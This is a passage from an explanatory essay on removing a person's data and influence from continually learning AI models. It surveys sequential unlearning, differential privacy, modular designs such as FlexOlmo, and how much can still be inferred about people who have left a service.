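- 0.75 if Ana never took part

Unlearning methods aim for 2. Like most definitions in the field, the one in *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) compares the unlearned model with one trained on the remaining records. Ben's 4 is a remaining record, so it stays, even though Ana helped cause it.

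There is a good case for this target. Ben did say 4, and he has not asked anyone to change it. Replacing his answer with a guess about what he would otherwise have said would make his data less accurate in order to honour Ana's request. But 0.75 is closer to what most people would mean by removing Ana's influence, and some cryptographers have set a similar standard. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) cites the principle that a company should end up in the same state whether someone submitted data and later deleted it or never contacted the company. The strictest deletion guarantees do not cover people who communicate with others, and in a continually learning system Ana communicates with Ben through the model even if they never meet.

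The operator cannot work out the 0.75 from its logs, which contain Ben's response to 5 but not to 0. A code editor's logs have the same gap. If a different model had suggested another line, nobody knows whether the programmer would have accepted it, and her file might have looked different by the next suggestion. The logs are reliable only until the two models first disagree. If they agree on 99% of suggestions, a session of 100 suggestions has about a 37% chance of no disagreement. An operator could simulate the missing responses, but the result would depend on how well it simulated people.

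When one ordinary user leaves a service with millions of others, the two versions of "without her" are probably almost identical. They can differ much more when many similar people leave, because those people may have shaped what everyone else saw.

Even the easier target is awkward for a system like Composer, which learns best from responses to its current version. To retrain without the 30-day user, the operator would have to replay other people's old responses to suggestions that the retrained model might never have made. This is possible but may produce a worse model. Researchers judge unlearning against retraining, which is a less reliable standard here than usual.

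### One deletion after another

When an operator removes people one at a time, each removal starts from the model the previous removal produced, so small errors can build up. In *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) worked out how many Newton steps (the corrections described in the previous section) keep these errors under control.

In Shang and colleagues' analysis, the number of steps needed for each deletion depends on what the operator keeps and what it guarantees. One step is enough if the operator keeps a private copy of the model without the added noise and guarantees each published version separately. It needs two steps if it keeps only the noisy published model, so that no hidden copy can leak deleted data. It also needs two if it keeps the private copy but guarantees the whole series of versions, which matters if someone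 saves them all. It needs three if it keeps no private copy and guarantees the whole series. The researchers tested this last, strictest case on a simple model with 300 weights and 1,200 records, deleting 300 records in a row and repeating this ten times. Only 14 of the 3,000 deletions needed more than three steps.

Guaranteeing a whole series of versions usually takes more noise, because an observer can combine the versions to filter some of it out. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, calculated how much more is needed when an operator sets a maximum number of deletions, M. If the operator adds fresh noise to each version, the variance of the noise has to be about M/5 times what a single release would need, or 20 times for 100 deletions. Kuang and Xia avoid almost all of this extra noise by keeping the old noise and adding a little more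 each time. The old noise cancels out when an observer compares two neighbouring versions, so the new noise only has to hide how much the method's error has changed since the last version. A little is enough because that change has a much lower limit than the whole error. Once another deletion would exceed the maximum, the operator has to retrain.

*Mo' Memory, Mo' Problems* (2025) studies unlearning on a continuous stream of data. It explains that new records, including those from new users, can restore a model's accuracy after deletions but cannot replenish its privacy budget, the total privacy loss that its privacy guarantee permits.

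The need to keep a model accurate also limits how many records an operator can remove. Sekhari and colleagues define deletion capacity as the largest number of records an operator can unlearn while keeping the model's expected error on new cases within 0.01 of the best possible. For n records and d weights, their method can delete roughly n/d^(1/4). Methods based on differential privacy, which limits how much a model can depend on any one record, can delete roughly n/d^(1/2) if they don't take into account which records people want removed. With a million records and 10,000 weights, Sekhari and colleagues' method could delete about 100,000 records and the differential privacy methods about 10,000, leaving out constants and smaller factors. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) later established the exact order of the limit for methods based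 on differential privacy. Sekhari and colleagues' formulas apply to convex models, so putting a chatbot's number of weights into them would be meaningless.

Even perfect unlearning cannot keep a model accurate if enough people withdraw and their data differs from the rest. Suppose a model estimates how often a coin lands heads from 1,000 tosses, of which 500 were heads. If the people who contributed 200 of the heads withdraw, perfect removal leaves 300 heads in 800 tosses, and the estimate falls from 50% to an incorrect 37.5%. Sekhari and colleagues use a similar example to motivate a proof that, for some problems, no method can safely delete more than a certain fraction of the data, even with access to everything that remains. Clinical trials have the same problem when the patients who leave differ from those who stay.

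An operator also has to decide what to keep for future deletions. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) study an operator that has only the trained model and the records it must remove. They show that different datasets can produce the same model but require different results after the same deletion. For example, the numbers 10 and 2 have an average of 6, and so do 10, 5 and 3. Removing the 10 should leave an average of 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, but someone who knows only the original average and the deleted number cannot tell which. Keeping a count of the records would solve this case. Larger models may need much more stored information, so an operator that promptly deletes its old logs, as users might want, may be unable to remove anyone's influence later.

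### When the model gives people a reason to leave

Many deletion guarantees assume that people decide to leave regardless of what the model has shown them. But someone may leave because an assistant has just mentioned her illness. Chourasia and Shah's *Forget Unlearning* (2022) gives an example in which security researchers show that a public model exposes members of a minority group, and many of those members then ask for deletion.

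*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed how such requests can break SISA, which trains separate models on shards of the data and combines their votes. Suppose the dataset contains exactly two copies of every record, and the operator divides the data at random among three shards. Each shard's model recognises only the records it was trained on. About two-thirds of the time, the two copies of a record fall into different shards, so two of the three models recognise it and the vote is correct. Otherwise, both copies fall into the same shard, only one model recognises the record, and the vote fails.

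Now suppose everyone whose record the system gets right asks for deletion. The only records left are pairs that share a shard, so the system gets them all wrong. An operator that retrained from scratch would divide the remaining records again and get about two-thirds right. SISA keeps the old division, which now reveals something about who left. Its guarantee of exact unlearning therefore fails, even though the operator followed every step correctly.

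Gupta and colleagues also broke the guarantee in experiments with small neural networks on three standard image datasets, this time with access to the separate models. Adding modest noise during training stopped the attack but reduced accuracy somewhat. They proved that methods like SISA can be safe if the published answers reveal very little about the random choices made in training, but they acknowledge that the proof gives no useful guarantee in most realistic settings. Some other methods don't have this weakness, including those that make no random choices or make them only after a request arrives.

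People also leave because others do. Benarroch and colleagues compare the model after each deletion with one that never had that person's data. This comparison resembles the 0.75 in the toy example, except that it holds everyone else's data and deletion requests fixed. They say this is legitimate only when people leave independently of one another. If a whole organisation leaves together, its members' requests have to count as one.

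In their experiments, they trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits, planted a user with 16 copies of one mislabelled image, and then deleted that user. An attacker tried to tell the resulting model from one that had never included the user. When the operator deleted all the images in one request, the attacker correctly picked which model in a pair had included the user 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the operator split the same images among eight requests and guaranteed each deletion separately, the figure rose to 74%, and the leakage was about three times what each guarantee allowed. The planted user was a worst case, and the attack hardly worked on an ordinary one. Still, a person who deletes her chats one by one could get weaker protection than someone who deletes them all at once, unless the operator links the requests.

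The method worked well when requests were independent. On a larger set of 2,480 writers, the classifier started at 88.4% accuracy. As 100 writers left one after another, its accuracy averaged 87.4% with 51 training steps per deletion and 81.0% with five. Retraining took 200 steps per deletion and ended at 88.3% accuracy.

### What happens in large networks

The proofs of lasting accuracy mostly concern convex models, and the evidence from deep networks is less encouraging. In *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied five unlearning methods repeatedly to image classifiers, with each request covering a random 1% of the training images. By the last request, the classifiers' accuracy on the images they had just been asked to forget was on average about 33% higher than when the same methods handled a single request. A model that had never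 seen those images would still recognise many of them, so high accuracy alone does not prove that unlearning failed. But the methods were changing the models less as requests accumulated.

Some of the removed material also came back. When each request covered a whole category of images, a method called SalUn at first removed the categories well. But in one run, the classifier later recognised many of the categories removed in about the 35th to 60th requests, without being shown the images again. Shi and colleagues attribute this to successive deletions pushing the model's weights in similar directions. For the model to stay stable, later changes have to become smaller or partly cancel earlier ones. They prove that this pressure exists in linear models and in a simplified account of neural networks, and their measurements of real networks fit it.

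Image generators have a similar problem. In *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-Based Regularization*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a model's reconstructions of a deleted face could become more like the original again as it unlearned other faces. Their method records how the model's responses change during each deletion and discourages later updates from reversing that change. They tested it by removing 48 memorised images from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one at a time. A removal counted as successful if none of 16 new pictures copied the image and their quality was acceptable. The method succeeded for 98.6% of the images, compared with 91.7% for the best earlier method.

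For language models, *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving the weights unchanged. The system turns each deletion request into written rules about which questions to refuse, then looks up the relevant rules for each question. The order of requests does not matter because new rules do not alter old ones. On Qwen3-14B and Llama-3-8B, the system refused more than 93% of questions about dangerous knowledge and less than 4% of ordinary test questions. As with other filters, the knowledge stays in the model, and the operator can restore a topic just by deleting its rules.

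These results come from very different settings:

| Work | Models | Deletion requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sekhari and colleagues | Convex | One batch, chosen to do the most damage |
| Gupta and colleagues | Any model in theory; small image networks in tests | Can depend on earlier versions |
| Shang and colleagues | Convex | Order fixed in advance |
| Kuang and Xia | Convex, with a fixed number of weights | Can depend on earlier versions |
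| Benarroch and colleagues | Convex | Independent of earlier versions and of one another |
| Shi and colleagues | Deep image classifiers | Random images or whole categories |
| Jeong and colleagues | Image generators | One image at a time |
| Pan and Wang | Language models, with unchanged weights | Several topics in a set order |

None of the tests on large networks covers a commercial assistant that learns from its users between deletions. New training might help such a model stay useful, or it might bring forgotten material back sooner.

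### Checkpoints, copies and successors

Unlearning changes one set of weights, but a system that updates quickly has produced many versions by the time the 30-day user opts out. If the operator removes her influence from only the latest version and later has to restore an older one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the restored version will still carry her influence.

Benarroch and colleagues' guarantee requires the operator to withdraw each old version when it releases a new one, and to keep no checkpoints that involve deleted records. Otherwise someone could compare versions and reconstruct those records. These requirements are hard to reconcile with good engineering because old checkpoints let an operator undo a harmful update, and some unlearning methods start from them. An operator could keep a few for emergencies, provided that before using one again it repeats every deletion made since that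 checkpoint was saved.

A company cannot remove someone's data from copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Cianfarani and Cohen describe a company that lets people request deletion before it releases a model for anyone to download. Bob tests the model, finds that it does not reveal his personal information, and makes no request. The company then removes other people's data, and the final model does reveal Bob's, when it is too late for him to do anything about it. This could happen in practice. Cianfarani and Cohen cite research in which removing the most exposed records from a model made other records easier to detect. In their other example, Alice uses a model that stays on the company's servers. When it starts repeating her information after several updates, she can still ask for deletion.

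A person's influence can also pass to a new model that learns from an old one's output. If the old model states a person's health condition and the operator includes that answer in the new model's training data, the new model can learn it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that traits can also pass through data that seems unrelated to them. They gave a model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything else. They then trained a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

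The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the models start from the same weights, a small enough step of training the student to imitate the teacher's output moves it towards the teacher, whatever the examples are about. Models from a single company often share starting weights, because the company may build several products from one base model. A competitor that trains its own model on the company's output usually starts from different weights. Starting again from random weights should help for the same reason, and it did when Lee and colleagues trained a new model to imitate an unlearned one.

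This does not show that one person's data would survive such a transfer. The preference for owls was strong and affected all the numbers, whereas one user's rejections might change a few suggestions slightly. Subliminal learning seems a more serious concern when thousands of people teach a model the same habit and then leave. Removing their records from the old model would not remove the habit from a sister model that had already learned it.

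### Whether later training washes early influence out

In convex models, new training soon removes most of the influence of deleted data, so an operator might argue that it doesn't need to remove anything itself. In Benarroch and colleagues' classifier, each training step on the remaining data shrinks the gap left by a deleted person by at least about 2%. At most 36% of the gap is left after 51 steps, and less than 1% after 255. Tab and Composer take many steps every day, and a user's rejection of a suggestion that no current version would make may soon have little effect.

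But this calculation holds other people's data fixed. In the toy model, Ana's 10 originally raised the weight by 5. If ten more people supply numbers and the operator compares the result with a model trained on the same ten numbers but not hers, the difference is about 0.005. If those ten people behave like Ben and are swayed by what they see, the difference between the real model and one that Ana never used is about 0.28, more than 50 times as large. If they accept whatever number is on the screen, her influence never fades. Real users fall somewhere in between, and those who usually accept an assistant's suggestions are closer to the last case.

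Large networks do not always forget quickly either. Jeong and colleagues tried continuing to train Stable Diffusion on other images. The average similarity between its pictures and the deleted ones fell from 0.65 to 0.25, but only 26% of the images met their standard for successful removal. The model had memorised these images, and the extra training was short compared with months of updates, but the result is still poor for anyone relying on time alone to remove their data.

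Relying on fading is therefore reasonable for a slight tendency that nobody can trace to one person, but not for her health condition. The operator would have to test each new checkpoint for that.

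## Designs that make a person's contribution removable or negligible

An operator can avoid much of the work of removing a person's contribution by planning for withdrawals before training. It can keep each person's contribution in a separate part of the system and delete that part when they leave, or it can train one shared model in a way that limits how much any one person can change it.

### Notes, databases and adapters

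People can already remove what they contribute to an assistant's memory. Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that a system remembers someone by reading selected notes, so she can delete one without anyone retraining the model. Google has been extending this kind of memory. Gemini's users can now see and edit what it remembers about them (Campbell, 2026, *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*). *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, 2026) announces a lasting memory for Google's system for running AI models on specially protected servers.

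A retrieval database works the same way on a larger scale. The system searches a store of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. An operator could save the 30-day user's rejections in a personal store, look up similar cases before each new suggestion, and delete the store when she leaves. The drawback for the operator is that nobody else benefits from what she taught the assistant.

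An adapter, like those in Kongsilp's experiments, is a small set of weights added to a fixed main model. Suppose one part of the model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. A low-rank adapter changes that part's output by adding the product of two smaller tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, to the original table. Together they hold 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. At that size, an operator could keep one adapter per user and delete it on request, as long as it trained each one only on that user's data. But many users may give too little feedback to train an adapter well.

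### Modules that a data owner can take back

FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies the same idea to organisations with a lot of data (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, *FlexOlmo*, 2025). Each data owner takes a copy of a public model with 7 billion weights and adds a second "expert", a block of weights that starts out identical to the original block and processes text alongside it. The owner freezes the public expert and uses its own data to train the new one and a router embedding, a list of numbers that represents the kind of text the new expert handles. Because every owner trains beside the same frozen expert, the new experts can work together later, even though no owner has seen another's data.

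Ai2 then combines the experts into one model. For each word fragment, a router compares the text with the embeddings and picks the experts that match best. The largest version has eight experts, uses four at a time and contains 37 billion weights.

The operator can remove an owner's data by deleting that owner's expert and router embedding, without retraining anything, whereas SISA requires retraining the affected shard. In an experiment, removing an expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks.

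They measured the cost of this separation with a four-expert version:

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Similar model trained on all the data together, with the same training compute but half the data | 46.3 |
| Similar model trained on all the data together, with twice the training compute | 51.5 |

Keeping the data apart lowered the score by 3.7 points when both models used all of the data, but didn't lower it when both used the same amount of computation. Running several experts at once also takes more computation per answer. A version with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much as an ordinary model with 7 billion weights.

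This design suits a newspaper or a hospital better than an individual. If one patient wants her records out of the hospital's expert, the hospital has to retrain that expert without them or try one of the unlearning methods described earlier. Giving every patient a separate expert is infeasible because each expert adds about 4 billion weights. *FlexMoRE* (2026) makes some experts much smaller by using low-rank adapters, but it still assigns experts to data owners such as organisations.

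### What leaks into the shared parts

FlexOlmo has an optional last step that weakens the separation. Each owner picks public documents that resemble its private ones, and the operator tunes all the router embeddings together on those documents. This raised the four-expert model's score from 46.7 to 47.8. If an owner leaves afterwards, the remaining embeddings still reflect its choice of documents. The operator could repeat the tuning without that owner's documents using modest compute, because tuning used 5 billion tokens, compared with 50 billion for training each expert.

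Some later designs keep the experts less separate. *MetaMoE* (Jiang, Chen and Pan, 2026) gets better results than FlexOlmo, partly by training all the experts together at the end on public data that stands in for the private data. Each expert's final weights may then depend on the others, so deleting one could leave traces of it behind. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) also lets operators remove experts, but it averages some weights across all of them. It recommends keeping the removed expert's weights in that average unless the operator needs perfect unlearning.

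In a continually learning system, influence can also spread between experts, however they are arranged. If the operator trains other experts on people's reactions to one expert's answers, some of that expert's influence passes to the others, just as Ana's passed to Ben.

An expert can also reveal some of its training data while it is in use. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and checked whether they could reproduce the rest. FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had never seen the data. The difference is small, but 0.6% of a hospital's records could cover many patients. Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025) suggests differentially private training for data owners who are worried about this.

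### A limit on each person's effect

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of training can depend on any one record or person. Let D be a dataset that includes the 30-day user, and D′ the same dataset without her. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the standard definition, in which a training method A has to satisfy this condition for any set of possible models S:

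P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S) + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Guo and colleagues define removal using ε and δ in the same way, but their definition compares models after a deletion, whereas this condition applies as soon as training ends. If ε and δ are small enough, the operator can meet the removal standard by doing nothing when she leaves.

When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so, ignoring δ, her data can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7. If 1% of models trained without her would output her illness, at most 2.7% of models trained with her would. An outsider who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance she took part cannot become more than 73% sure by studying the model. When ε is 8, that factor can reach 2,981, and the outsider could become 99.97% sure.

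The usual method of differentially private training caps how far each person's data can push the model's weights, then adds random noise. Suppose 1,000 people each push a weight by up to 1 in either direction, and the average push is 0.3. The total is 300, and no one person can change it by more than 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 hides each person's push but barely changes the total. For this update, it gives an ε just below 1 if δ is one in 100,000. With only 100 people, the total would be 30, and the same noise would be ten times as large relative to it. Companies with many users can therefore protect each of them with less loss of quality.

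### Protecting a record or a person

Many researchers apply the limit to each record, such as one email or one conversation, which gives less protection to people who contribute more records. By the simplest calculation, a limit of ε per record becomes a limit of k × ε for a person with k records.

Chua and colleagues illustrate the problem with emails from Enron, an American energy company. The median sender in their training data had two records, but one had 5,049. If ε is 1 per record, the median sender's data can change a probability by a factor of at most 7.4. For the busiest sender, the maximum factor has more than 2,000 digits, which is effectively no limit. Better calculations give lower figures, but busy users still get less protection.

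An operator can protect everyone equally by capping each person's total influence on the model, or by using only a few of each person's records. This protection makes the model less accurate. Chua and colleagues trained a small language model on up to ten emails per sender and measured its perplexity, or uncertainty about the next word. Perplexity rose from 19.5 without privacy protection to 28.5 with an ε of 8 per sender and 35.2 with an ε of 1, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

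Limiting the number of records each person contributes makes their contribution harder to detect, even without added noise. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether an outsider could tell that a model had trained on a particular person's documents. The researchers planted users in a set of news articles. When each planted user had 100 documents, the test scored 77%, while guessing would score 50%. With five documents each, it did little better than guessing.

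Someone who uses a coding assistant every day may leave thousands of records in a month, so a promise that covers only single records could sound reassuring but offer little protection.

### A budget that runs out

Each update that uses a person's data can reveal a little more about her, so the operator has to add up the privacy losses. Suppose each of the 144 updates in the 30-day user's first month has an ε of 0.1 for her. The simple total is 14.4, which allows a ratio of about 1.8 million. A more careful standard calculation, which accepts an extra one-in-a-million chance of failure, lowers the total to about 7.8 and the ratio to about 2,500. *Lifelong DP* (2022) points out that it is hard to set any upper limit on the total when a system keeps learning new tasks indefinitely.

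Google slows this growth in Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones, by limiting how often each phone contributes. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that an earlier version accepted one contribution per phone in a set period, such as six days. At that rate, the 30-day user would contribute to five updates in her first month, for a total ε of 0.5 and a ratio of about 1.6. The total still grows as long as she uses the keyboard. When it reaches the operator's maximum, the operator has to stop training on her data or weaken its promise.

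Gboard's new system collects encrypted data from many phones before training starts, so it can spread each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. Only programs on a published list can decrypt the data, and outsiders can inspect those programs to check the privacy guarantee. The system does not rerun a training round after releasing its results, because comparing the two results would filter out some of the noise that protects privacy. Phone owners can opt out, and the uploaded data is meant to become unreadable after a set time.

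Differential privacy also helps with the problem of Ana and Ben, because if Ana hardly changes the model that Ben sees, she hardly changes his answer either. *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* (Chan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for a whole series of released models, even when people's later behaviour depends on earlier versions. The guarantee covers the difference between the real system and one that Ana never used, a comparison that operators cannot make from their logs.

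If a system trains on every 100 contributions, removing Ana's from the first batch moves the 101st contribution into that batch, the 201st into the second, and so on, changing every later batch. Chan and colleagues avoid this by using batches of random size, so that adding or removing one contribution affects at most two neighbouring batches. Contributions have to wait longer before the system trains on them, and stronger privacy lengthens the wait. The guarantee covers one contribution at a time, so the limit is again looser for people who contribute often.

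### VaultGemma and the cost in quality

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google (2025) used differential privacy to train a language model with a billion weights from scratch, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in 9 billion. They gave it the openings of about a million passages from its training data and detected none that it had memorised. Every earlier Gemma model they compared it with had memorised some.

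On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for its non-private counterpart, Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, put VaultGemma's overall usefulness at about the level of non-private models from five years earlier.

VaultGemma's guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens (several hundred words) rather than each person. The same document could appear up to seven times in the training data, with each copy counted separately. Sinha and McKenna say that the model learns essentially nothing about a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. If a chatbot company used this method and the 30-day user mentioned her illness in 50 conversations, the model might still learn about it. Sinha and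 McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data together when a company can tell which data belongs to whom, as a chatbot company usually can.

VaultGemma still seems to be the largest public model trained with differential privacy from the start. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues still used it as their example in September 2026, in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). Google has used differential privacy internally to fine-tune larger models, with several billion weights, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026). Using it only during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, leaves the original training data unprotected. It could still protect users' chats if the company adds them only at that stage.

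Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning can also prevent a model from learning facts. They trained a model with 6 billion weights on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products newer than the model, and asked it to write about those topics. Before training, 32.9% of its claims were correct. Ordinary training raised this to 37.7%, but after private training with an ε of 8 it was 31.6%, about the same as before training. The noise wiped out the benefit even though an ε of 8, which allows a ratio of 2,981, looks like almost no protection.

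### How the designs compare on the five aims

| Aim | Personal notes and databases | Separate adapters or modules | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further collection | No | No, but owners of FlexOlmo modules keep their data to themselves | No |
| Deletion of stored records | Yes, if the operator deletes every copy | Only if someone also deletes the training data | No |
| Removal of influence on the model | Yes, because the weights never changed | Yes, unless shared parts also learned from the data | Limits influence but removes none |
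| No inference from others' data | No | No | No |
| No training on the withdrawal itself | No | No | Limits the effect of one person's departure |

An operator could combine these designs by keeping personal facts in notes that users can delete and limiting how much each user can influence the shared model during training. The operator would still need to offer an opt-out and have a way to delete its logs. Differential privacy is designed to preserve patterns that many people share, so the operator could still learn from a thousand people who all left after the same kind of suggestion.

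### Whether there is anything left to withdraw

Suppose the operator used a small ε for each user, and the 30-day user asks it to remove her influence. The operator could reply that a model trained without her would be much the same, so there is nothing worth removing. If she wants to keep her illness out of the model's answers, this is a good reply, and better than most promises to unlearn, because the protection still holds if someone compresses or retrains the model.

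Chan and colleagues' guarantee would let a user plausibly deny that she had ever taken part, but it is a poor reply if she objects to being used, because she would still have taken part. Similarly, someone who borrows a neighbour's bicycle overnight should ask first, even if they return it in perfect condition.

The operator could tell each user in turn that such a slight use is too trivial to need permission, even though users together taught the model everything it learned from them. This reasoning doesn't hold for groups, because the simple limit on their combined effect grows with the number of people. If 1,000 people leave together, that limit is 1,000 times ε, which is no limit in practice.

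If one person's data hardly changes a model, the company has a good reason not to retrain an old model for her. But it also has little reason to use her data again after she has said no, because it loses almost nothing by leaving her out of the next update.

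## What can still be inferred about someone who has left

Even if the company leaves the 30-day user out of every later update, its model may still be able to infer her illness. To do so, it needs a clue about her and a general rule that links the clue to the illness, such as that people who ask certain questions often have diabetes. The rule comes from other people's data, and sometimes the clue does too.

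Target learned to infer which customers were pregnant by studying the few who had joined its baby shower registry, according to Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*. Analysts identified what was distinctive about these women's shopping, then searched everyone else's records for similar purchases.

### Clues in a person's own writing

A language model learns many such rules from its training text. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes how someone can exploit them by giving the model something a person has written and asking for her age, location or gender. Suppose the 30-day user returns under a new account and complains that her fingertips are sore from testing before meals. She hasn't named an illness, but many people with diabetes have described the same thing, so the model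 can make a good guess.

*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) cites work by Staab and colleagues in which language models inferred people's age, location and occupation from indirect clues. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even fairly simple models could infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments. According to *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), this leakage of personal information can also build up over repeated conversations.

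These methods all need something the person wrote. They are less of a threat to someone who deletes her chats and never comes back, unless the company can connect her to an old forum post. But deleting the chats may not remove every clue. *Hidden Risks of Jev* also cites research on how the skills an AI agent learns can retain sensitive information from earlier conversations.

### What her friends give away

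Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, studied how much a person's friends reveal about what she will write next. They collected about 31 million public posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most often. From these, they estimated the highest accuracy any program could achieve in guessing a user's next word, without building such a program themselves.

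With only the user's own earlier posts, this upper limit averaged about 53%, and posts from eight or nine friends gave roughly the same figure. The researchers extrapolated to a much larger circle of friends and got about 61% without the user's own posts and 64% with them. Since 61 is about 95% of 64, they concluded that a platform could keep 95% of its potential accuracy after a user deleted her account.

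Most of that 95% doesn't depend on knowing who a user's friends were. When the researchers replaced the real friends with strangers, the limit still reached 51.2%, which is 80% of the maximum, because people use the same common phrases and discuss the same news. Using the real friends added only about ten percentage points. Guessing a user's next word is also very different from guessing her illness. Her friends' posts become less useful over time, partly because her departure changes what they write.

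Studies that try to infer particular facts about a person are more relevant to someone worried about her privacy. Several used data from Friendster, an early social network that numbered its users in the order they joined. Researchers can pick a moment in its history, treat everyone who joined later as a non-user, and check their guesses about those people against the profiles they eventually created.

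Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, did this for sexual orientation, using 3.4 million public profiles. They trained a classifier on the members at a given moment, then applied it to non-users, about whom it knew only which members had them as contacts. Friendster's records did not show who had shared a contact list, so the researchers simulated this. With 60% of people already in the network and 90% of them sharing their contacts, the classifier put about 52% of non-users with a friend inside into the correct group. (The groups combined gender and orientation.)

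This may not be much better than a simple guess, because 47% of the members who had stated a romantic interest were heterosexual men. The results for small groups are more revealing, because they show that a system can expose a few members of a group even when it misses nearly all of them. In a separate test on members whose orientation the researchers had hidden, the classifier found only 2% to 4% of the lesbians, but up to 60% of the women it labelled as lesbians were labelled correctly.

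Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, extended the Friendster audit to relationship status. Predictions about non-users improved as the network grew and as members shared more contacts. Each effect strengthened the other, because only friends who have joined can share their contacts. If half of a woman's friends have joined and half of those upload their contacts, a quarter of her friends have given the network her details. If both figures rise to 80%, nearly two-thirds have.

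Twitter provided a more realistic test because its data showed which users had installed the mobile app and so shared their contacts. In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) guessed the home city of people who had not yet joined by taking the most common city among their friends already on Twitter. Half of the guesses were within 68.7 km, compared with 6,308.9 km for guesses from randomly chosen users, and 32% named the right city. The random guesses are easy to beat because those users could be anywhere in the world, but 32% is still impressive for people with no account.

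These studies show that a company could build "shadow profiles" of non-users, but not that any company has, as Greenemeier notes in *Social Media Sites Can Profile Your Contacts*. The evidence that companies store contact details is better. In 2013, a bug revealed that Facebook had been collecting its users' phone numbers and email addresses from other people's contact lists. According to Sarigol and colleagues, Facebook officials denied this was a privacy breach, since members had submitted the information voluntarily, even though the people on those members' contact lists had not.

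### Whether a correct guess wrongs her

Researchers often explain differential privacy with the example of a study that finds smoking causes cancer. An insurer reads the study and raises a smoker's premium. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 smokers in the study developed cancer, which puts the risk at 15%. Without one of those 1,500, the estimate would be 14.99%. The smoker's premium goes up whether or not she took part. Differential privacy limits only the difference her own data can make, so by that standard the study has not violated her privacy.

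This seems right about the study, because nobody can own the fact that smoking causes cancer. If each participant could withdraw the finding, any one of them could stop everyone else from learning it, including smokers who would have quit. A smoker who never joined the study would have an equal claim to the finding, since it is just as true of her. For the same reason, the 30-day user cannot reasonably demand that the operator forget what her illness usually looks like.

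But besides reading a study, the insurer found out that this woman smokes and chose to charge her more. She has little to complain about if she told the insurer herself on a form that explained why it was asking, but she has a real complaint if it bought a guess from a chatbot company that had worked it out from her sister's messages. Her complaint is stronger if she had already left that company to keep it from knowing such things.

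People guess things about each other all the time. A waiter may suspect that a regular customer is pregnant when she stops ordering wine, and he does nothing wrong by noticing. A company that stores the same guess and acts on it for years is doing something much more serious, even if it used no secret information.

The guess may also be wrong. Suppose 20 people in every 1,000 have an illness, and a system detects 18 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. It flags 67 people, 49 of whom are healthy. Someone who has deleted all her data could be among those 49, with no record of her own to correct. She might reasonably object to the unfairness more than to the loss of privacy, a distinction Dwork and Mulligan (2013) make in the title of their essay, *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair*.

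### How a few people's consent affects everyone

Barocas and Nissenbaum call the effect of Target's registry the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people who agree to share their data let a company draw conclusions about everyone else. People benefit less from refusing when those few are more representative of the population.

A company needs data from only a small share of its users to make inferences about the rest. Suppose 1% of a service's 10 million users agree to share their data, and 30% of people who ask a particular question have a particular illness. If all 100,000 volunteers had asked that question, the company's estimate of the 30% rate would typically be off by about 0.14 percentage points. Data from the other 9.9 million users would improve the estimate very little. Refusing to share data therefore protects people much less than they may think.

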